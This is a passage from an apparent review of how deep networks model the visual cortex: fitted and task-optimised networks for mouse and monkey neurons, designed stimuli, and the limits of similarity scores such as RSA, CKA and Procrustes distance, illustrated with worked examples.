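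The researchers also tested the networks on five types of stimulus not used in training: still photographs, flashing dots, moving noise, fields of moving dots, and drifting Gabors, which are soft-edged patches of stripes. The networks with the shared core predicted responses to all five better than the single-mouse networks did. On Gabors, the shared-core networks scored above 0.55 after 16 minutes of natural video, while the single-mouse networks needed more than an hour.

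Classical experiments use such stimuli to measure what a neuron prefers, so Wang and colleagues ran the same measurements on the network. They compared about 30,000 neurons in three mice with their simulated counterparts. Among the 11% of neurons with the strongest predicted tuning to orientation, the preferred angle typically differed by 4 degrees between mouse and network. With a looser threshold covering 43% of neurons, the difference was 7 degrees.

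Earlier models trained on natural video had performed poorly on artificial stimuli. The new results are therefore good evidence that the network learned a general relation between images and responses, not just the regularities of natural scenes. They don't show that a core fitted to neurons generalises better than one trained on an image task, because all the networks in this comparison were trained on neurons.

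### From responses to anatomy

Wang and colleagues also applied their core to the MICrONS dataset. The MICrONS project recorded over 70,000 neurons in a single mouse, then used an electron microscope to reconstruct the same cubic millimetre of cortex, including some 500 million synapses (the connections between neurons). Each recording session supplied only about 42 minutes of training data. Networks trained on one session scored between 0.48 and 0.65, while those using the shared core scored between 0.58 and 0.76.

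The researchers treated each neuron's 512 readout weights as a "functional barcode". A simple classifier used the barcodes to identify which of four visual areas a neuron was in with 68% accuracy (chance was 25%) and which of 11 anatomical types it belonged to with 32% accuracy (chance was 9%). These types lie at different depths, where the microscope's image quality also differs, so the classifier might have been detecting depth. However, the barcodes still improved the predictions when the classifier was also given each neuron's depth. In companion studies, the barcodes helped predict which neurons form synapses with each other, beyond what physical proximity could explain.

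Training used no anatomical data, so these results are an independent check that held-out images cannot provide. They support the barcodes as descriptions of what each neuron responds to, because cells of different types, or with different partners, respond differently, and an accurate description should reflect those differences.

The results are much weaker evidence about the core, because another core that described the neurons equally well might produce equally informative barcodes. The network's design also differs from the brain's hierarchy of areas, because it predicts V1 and the higher areas from the same final layer.

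### Designing an image for one neuron

A network that predicts a neuron's response to any image can also help design an image that should excite the neuron strongly. Walker, Sinz and colleagues did this in five mice in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). On the first day they recorded over 2,000 V1 neurons in each mouse while it viewed 5,100 photographs. Overnight they trained a CNN with a three-layer core to predict the responses, fitting both the core and the readout to the neurons. For each of 150 neurons per mouse, they adjusted a random image to maximise the predicted response, the method that Khosla and Wehbe later used for voxels. Over the following days, Walker and colleagues showed the mice these images while recording the same neurons.

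Textbook models of V1 imply that the best image for a V1 neuron is a Gabor. Many of the designed images instead contained sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes. Walker and colleagues equalised brightness and contrast, then compared the designed images with several alternatives. One alternative came from a linear version of the network, which had the same architecture but no nonlinear steps in its core.

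| Compared with | Neurons tested | Stronger response to designed image | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best image from the linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best patch from 5,000 new photographs | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The last three comparisons come from a single mouse. Walker and colleagues also chose neurons that responded reliably and that both models predicted reasonably well, so the success rate would probably be lower for V1 as a whole. Even so, the designed images were unusually effective, since on average only 1.6% of the photographs produced more than half the response that a neuron gave to its designed image.

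In the same year, Bashivan, Kar and colleagues reported a similar experiment in area V4 of macaques, where designed images pushed neurons beyond their naturally occurring levels of activity. Unlike the mouse study, which achieved control with a network core fitted to neurons, this one used a task-optimised core. The researchers trained the network on more than a million labelled images, as Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity* describes. They used the monkeys' neurons only to fit the map from the network's features to each recording site.

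### Good control with poor prediction

Driving a neuron strongly is easier than predicting its response to every synthetic image. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, tested 38 vision networks on V4 recordings from three macaques. The monkeys had viewed images of objects on natural backgrounds and abstract patterns produced by an optimisation procedure. The networks' internal weights had not been trained on the V4 recordings. Ren and Bashivan fitted only a regression from each network's features to the neurons' responses, using the natural images.

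With ResNet-50, the fitted model predicted 85% of recording sites well (a correlation above 0.6) on new natural images. On the synthetic images, it predicted only 38% of sites well, and the correlation was below 0.4 for 40% of sites. Fitting the regression on synthetic images instead improved predictions for synthetic images, but the fit hardly transferred to natural ones. The features could therefore predict responses well to either kind of image, but fitting on only one kind did not produce weights that worked for both.

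These results are compatible with successful control. To excite a neuron, a model only has to find an image that produces a large response. To score well on a whole set of synthetic images, it must also predict how the neuron's responses to them differ, and those differences may be small if many of the images excite the neuron similarly.

Ren and Bashivan also found that a network's layers were hard to tell apart using natural test images. For many sites, the first layer of ResNet-50 predicted responses to natural images almost as well as the best layer, but later layers often did much better on synthetic images. A researcher who used only natural images to decide which layer corresponds to V4 could therefore choose one that predicts responses to other kinds of images poorly.

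The contrast between this poor generalisation and the success of Wang and colleagues does not show that neural fitting is the better approach, because the studies differed in species, brain area and stimuli. Optimised patterns may also be harder to predict than dots or noise. To compare the approaches fairly, researchers would have to test both kinds of core on the same neurons, with the same images and equally large readouts.

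### What control of a neuron proves

Designing images to excite a neuron is a demanding test of a model because the search looks for the highest predicted response anywhere in image space. If the network wrongly predicts a strong response to some odd pattern, the search is likely to find it, much as an adversarial attack finds a classifier's weak points. The neurons responded strongly to the designed images, which shows that the network was roughly right about them, even for images quite unlike the photographs it learned from. The responses also show that Gabors are not the best stimulus for many V1 neurons, a finding about the mouse brain that does not depend on the choice of network.

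However, the designed image depends only on the response the network predicts for each image. Two networks that predicted the same responses would lead to the same image, even if they computed those responses in entirely different ways.

Researchers can also control a neuron without any model of it. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used a network to generate pictures, measured the neuron's firing in response, and kept varying the pictures that excited it most until they found highly effective ones. Control has worked with a core fitted to neurons, with a core trained on object labels, and with no core at all, so a network's success at controlling neurons is poor evidence that its core computes as the brain does.

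For some purposes this doesn't matter. Neuroscience News quotes the monkey team saying such models are useful "whether you understand how the model works or not". Medical Xpress' *Study shows that artificial neural networks can be used* (2019) reports the team hoped the approach might one day help treat mood disorders.

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), Ding, Tran and colleagues designed images to study invariance, a neuron's tendency to keep responding strongly while certain features of the image change. They then measured invariance in a foundation model of the MICrONS neurons and compared it with the wiring. Neurons that received a connection tended to be more invariant than the neurons that sent it. They used the network to measure what each cell responds to, and took the evidence about the circuit from electron microscopy.

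### Inside the mouse model

In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined the internal units of the network from Wang and colleagues as a physiologist would examine neurons. They showed the network gratings, moving lines and moving dots, each drifting in eight directions, and sampled 2,000 units from each stage they studied. They compared these units with recordings from the retina and V1 of mice that had viewed the same kinds of stimuli.

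One comparison used four standard measures of similarity, among them representational similarity and linear prediction. Averaged over the four, the scores were as follows:

| Stage of the network | Similarity to retina | Similarity to V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder (range over six layers) | 0.26–0.33 | 0.21–0.32 |
| Recurrent stage | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Readout features | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Final output | 0.34 | 0.48 |

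The network's recurrent stage was the closest match to both the retina and V1, whereas a network that followed the same route as the mouse should resemble the retina in its early layers and V1 in its later ones. Similarity to V1 then fell at the readout features and partly recovered at the output, where the network combines those features into predictions for individual neurons. The network seems to reach a fairly V1-like representation and then turn it into something less like V1 before making its predictions.

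Bertram and colleagues mapped the units and found further differences that the averages do not show. Units are close together on the map if they respond to the same stimuli with a similar time course. Neurons from the mouse retina form separate clusters that correspond to known cell types, while V1 neurons spread out continuously. The network's readout features formed the most sharply separated clusters of any stage, and the units within each cluster responded almost identically. Real neurons vary more, even within a single retinal cell type. The final output spread out continuously, like V1, but many of its simulated neurons responded only briefly to a stimulus, which did not match the V1 recordings.

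The encoder also contained a large group of units that responded strongly to everything and had no counterpart in the retina. Bertram and colleagues traced the group to the way convolutional layers fill in missing pixels at the edges of an image. Later stages of the network filter the effect out, which makes the mismatch less serious. The team also found the same artefact in the much smaller V1 model described in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025).

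Responses also developed differently over time, which Bertram and colleagues treat as the closest of their measures to computation itself. In real retina and V1, population activity follows a different path for each type of stimulus. In the network's encoder, activity mostly rose the same way for every stimulus, even though the encoder's filters extend over time. Separate paths appeared only at the recurrent stage, where they were about as tightly bundled as in V1 but crossed far less often. Recording noise could explain some of the extra crossings in V1, although Bertram and colleagues argue that noise alone would also have disturbed the earlier parts of the paths.

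Wang and colleagues never trained the encoder to match the retina, so the mismatch doesn't contradict their results. But it does show that fitting the final output to tens of thousands of neurons did not make the intermediate stages follow the same sequence as the mouse visual system, which their scores could not show. Bertram and colleagues suggest adding recurrence to the early layers, since the retina processes features and timing together, and giving the readout fewer and more mixed features. They haven't yet tested either change. They studied only one network with a narrow range of stimuli, so the intermediate stages of other fitted networks might be more like the brain's.

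### Do retrained copies agree?

Retrained copies of a network can differ internally even if they learn from the same data, as Seeliger and colleagues found with fMRI. This matters if researchers use readout weights to sort neurons into functional types. If the core contains two nearly identical features, one copy might give a neuron weights of 1 and 0 on them, while another gives it 0.5 on each. The two copies would make almost the same predictions, but the neuron's set of readout weights, or barcode, would differ between them.

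Turishcheva, Burg and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility of predictive networks for mouse visual cortex*, tested how much this happens. They trained three copies of each of several CNNs on V1 responses from seven mice, changing only the random starting weights. They then grouped the neurons by their readout weights and measured how well the groups agreed between copies, using the adjusted Rand index:

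ARI = (A − E) / (M − E)

A is the number of pairs of neurons that both copies place in the same group, E is the number expected by chance, and M is the average number of same-group pairs in the two copies. The index is 1 if the groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

The copies agreed less when the networks used a newer readout, which takes features from a single position, than with the older factorised readout, which weights the whole image. The networks with the newer readout still predicted the neurons substantially better. Penalising large weights more heavily made the groups look more distinct but did not make the copies agree on them any better. In this case, neither better prediction nor clearer-looking types reliably indicated whether the types would reappear in a retrained network.

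Turishcheva and colleagues did find ways to improve agreement, including adjusting the penalty for each neuron separately and removing half of the core's features. Removing the features did not reduce accuracy, so many of them were evidently redundant, as in the example of the two weights. Despite these improvements, the older readout still reproduced the neurons' tuning, such as their sensitivity to orientation, more consistently across copies.

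Wang and colleagues' barcodes come from a readout of the newer kind. When the same MICrONS neuron appeared in more than one recording session, its barcodes resembled each other more than they resembled those of neighbouring neurons. All those barcodes used the same frozen core, so this shows only that a barcode is repeatable once the core is fixed. Turishcheva and colleagues asked what happens when the core is trained again. A barcode can therefore be reliable for comparing neurons within one model without uniquely describing what each neuron computes.

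Changing the architecture can produce larger differences. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight networks to predict V1 activity in freely moving mice. The networks differed only in the part that processes each video frame. Two of them predicted the neurons almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533, but differed considerably in what they represented. Lima and colleagues froze the networks and trained simple classifiers on their internal features. On a test with eight orientations, where guessing would give 12.5%, the classifiers reached 78% accuracy with one network's features and 61% with the other's. They did equally well with both networks' features on a test of detecting faint patterns.

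Even so, across the eight networks, those that predicted the neurons better tended to have features that made orientation and contrast easier to read out. Their activity also tended to be spread over more dimensions, making it more like activity in real V1. To measure this spread, Lima and colleagues ranked the dimensions by how much of the variation in activity each one carries. The variation in dimension *k* falls roughly as k^(−α). In mouse V1, α is close to 1, so the tenth dimension carries about a tenth as much variation as the first. The decline was steeper in all the networks, but α tended to be lower in the better predictors, with a correlation of −0.81. This trend is only suggestive because it comes from eight networks in one family.

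The trend may not extend to the networks' predicted responses. Lima and colleagues cite Liscai and colleagues (2025), who found that networks could predict individual V1 neurons well while getting the spread of activity across the population wrong. Correcting the spread required an additional constraint during training, which made the predictions of individual neurons less accurate.

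## What similarity scores miss

The V1 networks that Lima and colleagues compared could have almost the same similarity score and still differ in how easily a classifier could read orientation from them. This is possible because every similarity score is unaffected by some changes to a representation. Researchers want some of this insensitivity. Nobody knows which unit of a network should correspond to which neuron, so a useful score must not depend on the order of the units. But some of the differences that a score misses matter for how a network computes.

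### Four scores and the changes they ignore

Suppose researchers show the same images to a brain and to a network. Table *B* holds the brain's responses, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron or voxel. Table *N* does the same for the network's units. The researchers first subtract each column's average. In the formulas below, ‖·‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

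Linear predictivity, the most common score for fitted networks, measures how well a readout *W* turns the network's activity into the brain's responses:

R² = 1 − ‖B − NW‖² / ‖B‖²

An R² of 0.9 means the readout reproduces 90% of the variance in the responses. With unrestricted weights, the readout can undo any rotation of the network's features and any stretching of individual features, and it can give zero weight to features the brain lacks, so none of these differences affects the score. A ridge penalty makes stretching matter somewhat, because a feature with small values needs large weights, which the penalty discourages.

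A similarity score can become meaningless if it allows too much freedom in matching one set of responses to another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a score unaffected by any reversible linear change is essentially the same for every network with at least as many units as there are images. Encoding models often use many more features than there are images, so linear predictivity is informative only because researchers penalise large weights and test on held-out images.

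Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids fitting a readout. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed it so that researchers could compare brains and models without matching their individual units. The score correlates the distances *D* between the response patterns to each pair of images, *i* and *j*, in the two systems:

RSA = corr(Dᵢⱼ^brain, Dᵢⱼ^network), over all pairs of images

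With straight-line distances, the score stays the same if the whole population's activity rotates or flips, if every unit's activity shifts by a constant, or if all activity grows by the same factor. Many researchers correlate the ranks of the distances. In that case, any change that preserves their order also has no effect.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, uses dot products in place of distances. The dot product *K* of two images' response patterns is large when both images push the population away from its average in the same direction. CKA is the cosine similarity between the brain's dot products and the network's:

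CKA = Σ Kᵢⱼ^brain Kᵢⱼ^network / √(Σ (Kᵢⱼ^brain)² × Σ (Kᵢⱼ^network)²)

CKA ignores rotations, reflections, constant shifts and overall scale, but it changes if one feature is stretched more than another. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because they found that networks trained from different random weights develop similar large dimensions, so the relative sizes of features seemed to be a meaningful part of the representation. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that CKA is identical to RSA if RSA uses squared distances, centres the tables of distances and compares them by cosine similarity.

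Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating or reflecting one set of responses to fit the other as closely as possible:

d = min_Q ‖B − NQ‖

Here *Q* can be any rotation or reflection, and researchers can add columns of zeros if one table is narrower. To remove the effect of overall scale, they convert the distance into an angle θ. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, proved that the cosine of this angle equals another score, the normalised Bures similarity (NBS):

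NBS = cos θ = ‖BᵀN‖₊ / (‖B‖ ‖N‖)

where ‖·‖₊ is the sum of a table's singular values, which measure its size along each of its independent directions. Some researchers report 1 − θ/90° instead, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The angle ignores the same changes as CKA. As *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) points out, both treat rotations as irrelevant, and a rotation can completely change what each unit responds to.

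In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, Alex Williams warns against confusing prediction with similarity. A network may predict a brain well even though the brain predicts the network poorly, so linear predictivity depends on the direction of the comparison. The geometric measures RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance give the same result in both directions. Williams takes a high predictivity score to mean the network contains the information needed to reconstruct the brain's responses, and a high geometric score to mean the two systems organise their information in the same way. Both readings depend on how high the score is, and even a score very close to 1 can leave out something important.

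### A near-perfect score without the category

Suppose a brain area has ten neurons whose activity varies equally strongly. Nine respond identically to an image's brightness, and the tenth responds only to whether the image shows an animal. If brightness is unrelated to the presence of animals, the area's responses have two independent dimensions, with brightness accounting for 90% of the variance and the presence of animals for 10%. Suppose also that a network reproduces the brightness dimension exactly and contains nothing else.

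A readout predicts nine of the neurons perfectly and the animal neuron not at all, so R² for the whole area is 0.90. If researchers report the median neuron's score, as Yamins and colleagues did for IT, that score is 1.

To calculate CKA here, we can describe each system by its variances along the two dimensions, which are (9, 1) for the brain and (9, 0) for the network. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two lists:

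CKA = (9 × 9 + 1 × 0) / (√(9² + 1²) × 9) = 9/√82 = 0.994

NBS uses standard deviations, the square roots of the variances, so the lists become (3, 1) and (3, 0):

NBS = (3 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (√(3² + 1²) × 3) = 3/√10 = 0.949

The Procrustes angle is therefore about 18 degrees, or 0.80 on the rescaled measure. The version of RSA that is equivalent to CKA gives 0.994. Yet a classifier given the network's activity would do no better than chance at telling whether an image showed an animal, while one given the brain's responses would always be right.

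The same calculation for three other networks shows what each score rewards:

| What the network represents | R² | CKA | NBS | Rescaled angle | Can a classifier detect animals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness only | 0.90 | 0.994 | 0.949 | 0.80 | No |
| Brightness, plus unrelated noise as strong as the animal signal | 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.900 | 0.71 | No |
| Brightness, plus the animal signal at a tenth of its amplitude | 1.00 | 0.994 | 0.959 | 0.82 | Yes |
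| Animals only | 0.10 | 0.110 | 0.316 | 0.20 | Yes |

CKA is the same to three decimal places for a network with a faint animal signal and a network without one. Linear predictivity distinguishes these two networks, because an unpenalised readout can amplify the faint signal and reach an R² of 1. But linear predictivity can't distinguish a network that represents animals faintly from one that represents them as strongly as the brain does.

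The example is simplified, and real brains may not encode broad categories in a dimension with so little variance. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) examined a set of dimensions for describing objects. The dimensions with the most variance captured broad properties, such as whether an object is food or an animal, while those with the least captured details, such as whether it is fluffy or orange. The study also found that RSA was much less likely to detect a dimension if its variance was low. In practice, RSA may therefore be more likely to miss fine distinctions than broad categories.

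Real scores also leave much more room for missing information than this example does. Gokce and colleagues report a noise-corrected correlation of 0.69 for the Natural Scenes Dataset, which corresponds to roughly half of the explainable variance. We can't tell from the score alone what the other half contains.

### Optimising random numbers to match a brain

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, examined how much a high score guarantees, using electrode recordings from five experiments on monkeys. Two were vision experiments, one recording IT neurons' responses to objects in eight categories and the other recording V1 and V2 neurons' responses to textures and noise. In the others, monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots, or reached in one of eight directions.

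For each dataset, Cloos and colleagues started with a table of random numbers the same size as the recordings. They calculated how a small change to each number would affect a chosen similarity score, changed all the numbers slightly to raise the score, and repeated this until it was close to its maximum of 1. As the score rose, they trained classifiers to recover a task variable from the table, such as the object's category or whether the monkey was attending to colour or motion. They could then compare the classifiers' accuracy with what they obtained from the real recordings.

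A similarity score near 1 did not guarantee that a synthetic dataset contained the task information. For recordings from the frontal eye field, an area that helps control eye movements, decoders never recovered that information as accurately from datasets optimised for CKA or unpenalised regression as from the real data. Ridge regression with cross-validation had the same problem at some penalty strengths, so testing on held-out conditions does not fully solve it.

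Cloos and colleagues found no single threshold for a good score, meaning one at which the classifiers recovered about 90% of the task information in the recordings. For one dataset from prefrontal cortex, the required score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. The rescaled Procrustes angle had to exceed 0.5 for that dataset but 0.8 for the frontal eye field, so a score of 0.7 on this measure could be high enough in one study and too low in another.

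To find the cause, Cloos and colleagues divided the recordings into principal components, which are independent dimensions ranked by how much variance they carry. The random tables acquired the largest component first. They acquired the smaller components much earlier when optimised for the Procrustes angle than when optimised for CKA. When the researchers replaced the recordings with random data that had the same variances, they got nearly the same curves. So the order of the components depended mainly on the distribution of variance and hardly at all on anything specific to neurons.

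They also derived the effect mathematically. If noise of equal strength replaces one component, NBS falls by roughly that component's share of the total variance, while CKA falls by its share of the total *squared* variance. In the ten-neuron example, the losses are 1/10 for NBS and 1/82 for CKA. Converting NBS to an angle makes small losses even more visible, because the angle changes quickly when its cosine is near 1.

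This explains why some scores constrain a representation more than others. On the frontal eye field data, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but a high CKA score was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that near-perfect CKA does imply a good Procrustes match, but a CKA score of 0.994 is evidently not close enough to perfect to rule out the loss of a tenth of the variance.

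The choice of measure can also change which model appears most brain-like. Cloos and colleagues compared recurrent networks trained on the dot-judging tasks with recordings from monkeys doing the same tasks. Different measures ranked the networks differently. They also gave different answers on whether the networks resembled the recordings more than a crude baseline that averaged away every difference between experimental conditions. Across a larger collection of models, *Contravariance Theory* cites correlations of 0.73 between ridge regression and RSA, 0.67 between ridge regression and CKA, and 0.64 between RSA and CKA. The measures therefore usually agree on the broad trend, but a small difference between two models on a single measure does not mean much. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) likewise concludes that the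 measures capture different kinds of structure and that none fully describes a match.

### Does the lesson apply to fitted networks?

Cloos and colleagues adjusted the activity patterns directly. For the IT recordings, with 3,200 images and 168 neurons, they could change each of 537,600 numbers independently. A network can't do this, because it must compute its activity from the images, using the same weights for all of them. Features that help it reproduce the largest dimensions of the brain's responses may also carry information about the smaller ones. The experiment therefore shows that activity patterns can score high while missing important information, but not how often this happens in trained networks.

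Fitting a network to the brain resembles the experiment by Cloos and colleagues in one respect, since both make many small changes that improve a match with recordings. When training minimises squared error, a dimension with a tenth of the variance can account for at most a tenth of the improvement, so training will tend to favour larger dimensions unless the researchers rescale the responses. The similarity loss in the mouse study by Li, Brendel and colleagues is even closer to the scores that Cloos and colleagues optimised, because it compares how alike pairs of images are in the two systems. A network could probably eliminate much of that loss by reproducing only the coarse structure of the target. That would fit the finding by Attias and colleagues that similarities between pixels could replace the mouse data without loss of robustness.

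Gokce and colleagues also included labelled photographs in their fine-tuning, so the networks had to keep the information needed to name objects. This ensures that the information reaches the last layer, but not that the layer matched to IT represents categories as strongly as IT does, or in the same form. The same is true of co-trained networks.

The lesson applies most directly to response-optimised networks, because they have no image task. But researchers can test for the information separately, as Khosla and Wehbe did. Their classifiers could identify celebrities from the predicted responses of the fusiform face area, which would hardly have been possible if the network had captured only the coarse structure of those responses. Such a test takes little effort and can detect information that the similarity score misses. Running the same classifier on the recordings would also show whether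 the network has more or less of the information than the brain area does, though this comparison is harder with fMRI because noise limits what a classifier can extract.

### The choice of images and neurons

Every score also depends on which images and neurons the researchers include. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) measured how much the choice of stimuli matters in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, a study of speech models. They used RSA to compare 27 representations of speech with the known acoustic arrangement of vowels in 15 languages. Trained models scored about 0.05 higher than simple sound features did. Switching to a different set of the same number of vowels shifted the gap between two representations' scores by 0.146 on average. Changing the number of vowels had almost no effect.

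These choices changed the rankings of the languages but not those of the models. The effects may differ in size for vision, but the underlying problem still applies. Similarly, in Ren and Bashivan's V4 study, layers of a network that looked alike on natural images differed widely on synthetic ones. If the test images hardly vary in some property, a network can lose information about that property with almost no drop in its score.

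Small samples also bias CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses the bias that pushes the score towards its maximum when there are few images and many units, as is common in neuroscience. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) add in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that the usual corrections account for the limited number of images but not for recording only some of an area's neurons. Statistical corrections can reduce both biases but can't restore information that CKA leaves out by design.

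### Digit classifiers with the same scores and different units

Two networks may contain the same information but divide it differently among their units. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such networks in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. They trained small CNNs, each with two convolutional layers followed by an output layer, to recognise handwritten digits, and treated the 800 units just before the output as a population of neurons.

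Researchers trained 20 ordinary networks to classify images of digits, and 20 "clustered" networks with an additional goal. They labelled each unit in the clustered networks with the digit that excited it most, then trained units with the same label to respond more alike across images and units with different labels to respond less alike. Units in the ordinary networks typically responded to several digits to different degrees, while units in the clustered networks tended to respond sharply to a single digit. Both groups of networks classified about 98.5% of digits correctly.

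Bertram and colleagues compared the clustered networks with ordinary ones, and also compared the ordinary networks with each other:

| Measure | Ordinary with ordinary | Clustered with ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of unit organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |

On the three usual measures, a clustered network was as similar to an ordinary one as two ordinary networks were to each other, with no significant differences. But the measure that Bertram and colleagues propose, shown in the last row, dropped by almost half.

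The networks also differed in how they computed their answers. The researchers estimated how much each unit contributed to the output for each digit from the unit's activity and the effect of slightly changing it. In the clustered networks, fewer units accounted for each digit, and different digits relied less on the same units, with the overlap between their contributions falling from 0.46 to 0.41. In the second convolutional layer, channels that preferred the same digit were also much more likely to have similar weights.

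The difference in behaviour was small. When Bertram and colleagues blurred the digits heavily, the ordinary networks averaged 31.8% correct and the clustered ones 28.2%. The difference was statistically significant when averaged over the strongest blur levels, but not at any single level. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the two groups differ internally than that this difference affects their behaviour.

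RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance can by definition miss such differences, because a rotation can turn units with mixed preferences into specialists without changing the distances between images. The experiment shows that an extra training goal can produce these differences with almost no loss of accuracy. The scores did fall when the researchers made the clustering goal five times stronger, to 0.936 for CKA and 0.897 for RSA. All these networks had the same architecture, and networks with different architectures can also fit the brain equally well.

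Bertram and colleagues found something similar in recordings of mouse retina and visual cortex. They selected groups of about 100 neurons that either covered the full range of response types or came from ten tight clusters of neurons with similar responses. Both groups usually resembled the full population about equally well. In the retina, for example, CKA was 0.97 for the broad group and 0.98 for the clustered one. A model could therefore match the overall geometry of an area's responses while reproducing only some of the response types.

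Bertram and colleagues did not test linear predictivity, the main score for fitted networks. It is stricter about the brain, since the readout has to predict each recorded neuron. But the readout can use any linear combination of the network's units, so a good prediction doesn't require any single unit to behave like a neuron.

### Comparing how units are organised

RSA treats each image as a point and identifies which images lie close together. Bertram and colleagues propose a measure that instead uses maps in which each point is a unit and neighbouring units respond alike, like the map they drew for the mouse foundation model. On these maps, the units of the clustered digit networks form separate groups, while those of the ordinary networks spread out continuously.

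To compare two maps, the researchers use the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. Because nobody knows which units correspond, the method searches for the matching that best preserves the distances within each map:

GW = √( min_π Σ (aᵢₖ − bⱼₗ)² πᵢⱼ πₖₗ )

where aᵢₖ is the distance between units *i* and *k* on one map, bⱼₗ is the distance between units *j* and *l* on the other, and πᵢⱼ is the extent to which unit *i* is matched with unit *j*. If two units are far apart on one map but their partners are close together on the other, the pair adds to the distance. The researchers convert the result to a similarity by dividing it by the distance to a map with all its points in one place, and subtracting from 1.

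The additional training goal changed the property that the measure describes, so the drop from 0.958 to 0.502 in the digit networks mainly confirms that the training worked. It is not independent proof that the measure captures computation. The differences in contributions, weights and blur robustness are more informative because training did not target them directly. But the clustering goal also made the units more sharply tuned, and Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the effects of sharper tuning from those of the map's shape.

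The measure also uses only the distances between units on the same map, so it ignores what the units respond to. Ten clusters of units that respond to ten digits could match ten clusters with the same spacing that respond to ten kinds of animal. Drawing the map involves several processing steps with their own settings, although maps of mouse retina and V1 kept their general form when the researchers varied the main settings. Bertram and colleagues have not yet checked the measure against known circuit differences in comparisons between a model and a brain. They offer it as a complement to the usual scores and to tracing circuits directly. Other researchers have proposed stricter tests.

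### What the usual scores still tell us

Bertram and colleagues write that their results "do not invalidate" the usual measures. They think RSA and CKA remain informative about what can be read out of a population for a given set of stimuli. They note that earlier work had already established this, and that nobody designed these scores to show that two systems share a mechanism.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) analyse this mathematically in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They define a task as a list of target values, one for each image, and find the best linear readout of those values from each system, with a penalty on large weights. CKA equals the average agreement between the two systems' readouts over all possible tasks, rescaled to have a maximum of 1. They also prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference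 between the readouts, but the reverse need not hold. This fits the one-way relation that Cloos and colleagues found between the two scores.

The average matters because a brain area may supply information for many purposes. If a downstream area can easily use whatever a linear readout can extract, two populations with high CKA give it much the same information overall. But the average can be high even when the systems completely disagree on one task. In the ten-neuron example, CKA is 0.994, although the two systems' readouts for detecting animals don't agree at all because the network has no animal signal to read out. Researchers who care about a particular ability can instead calculate the agreement for that task alone, as Harvey and colleagues suggest for testing specific hypotheses.

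## Different networks that fit the brain equally well

If two networks predict the same brain response to every image, they get the same score on any measure that uses only the responses. Statisticians call a model non-identifiable when the data can't distinguish it from the alternatives.

The simplest case involves only the readout. Let *f* be the list of a layer's features for an image, and let *W* be the readout weights that turn them into predicted responses. For any reversible matrix *A*,

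W f = (W A⁻¹)(A f)

A network with the features *A f* and the readout *W A*⁻¹ therefore makes the same prediction as the original for every image. Suppose a layer has two features, one for faces and one for hands, with values of 3 and 1 for some photograph. If a voxel's weights on them are 2 and 1, the prediction is 7. Another layer might contain only the sum and the difference of these features, which are 4 and 2. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the prediction is again 7. The two layers make the same prediction for every other photograph too, although the second has no unit for faces alone. A ridge penalty would favour the second layer only because its weights are smaller, which has nothing to do with the brain.

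This ambiguity is fairly mild, because both layers contain the same information in a form that a linear readout can use. In a deeper case, the processing steps themselves differ. Suppose a neuron's response is the product of two signals, *x* and *y*. One network could multiply them directly, while another could rely on the identity

xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²]

and so add and subtract the signals, square both results, and take a quarter of the difference. If *x* is 3 and *y* is 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4, or 6. The two networks agree for every possible input, but no matrix converts the intermediate results of one into those of the other. Recording the neuron for longer would not reveal which method the brain uses. Researchers would have to record the intermediate steps or interfere with them.

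Real networks only approximate the brain's responses, and researchers compare them on a limited set of images, so many more networks can fit equally well than these exact examples suggest.

### Three kinds of hierarchy

In task-optimised CNNs, early layers tend to predict V1 best and later layers tend to predict V4 best. One interpretation is that a network needs a hierarchy like the visual system's in order to predict it. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, tested this idea. They began by separating three meanings of "hierarchy":

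- In a compositional hierarchy, computing the responses of a later area takes more nonlinear steps than computing those of an earlier one.
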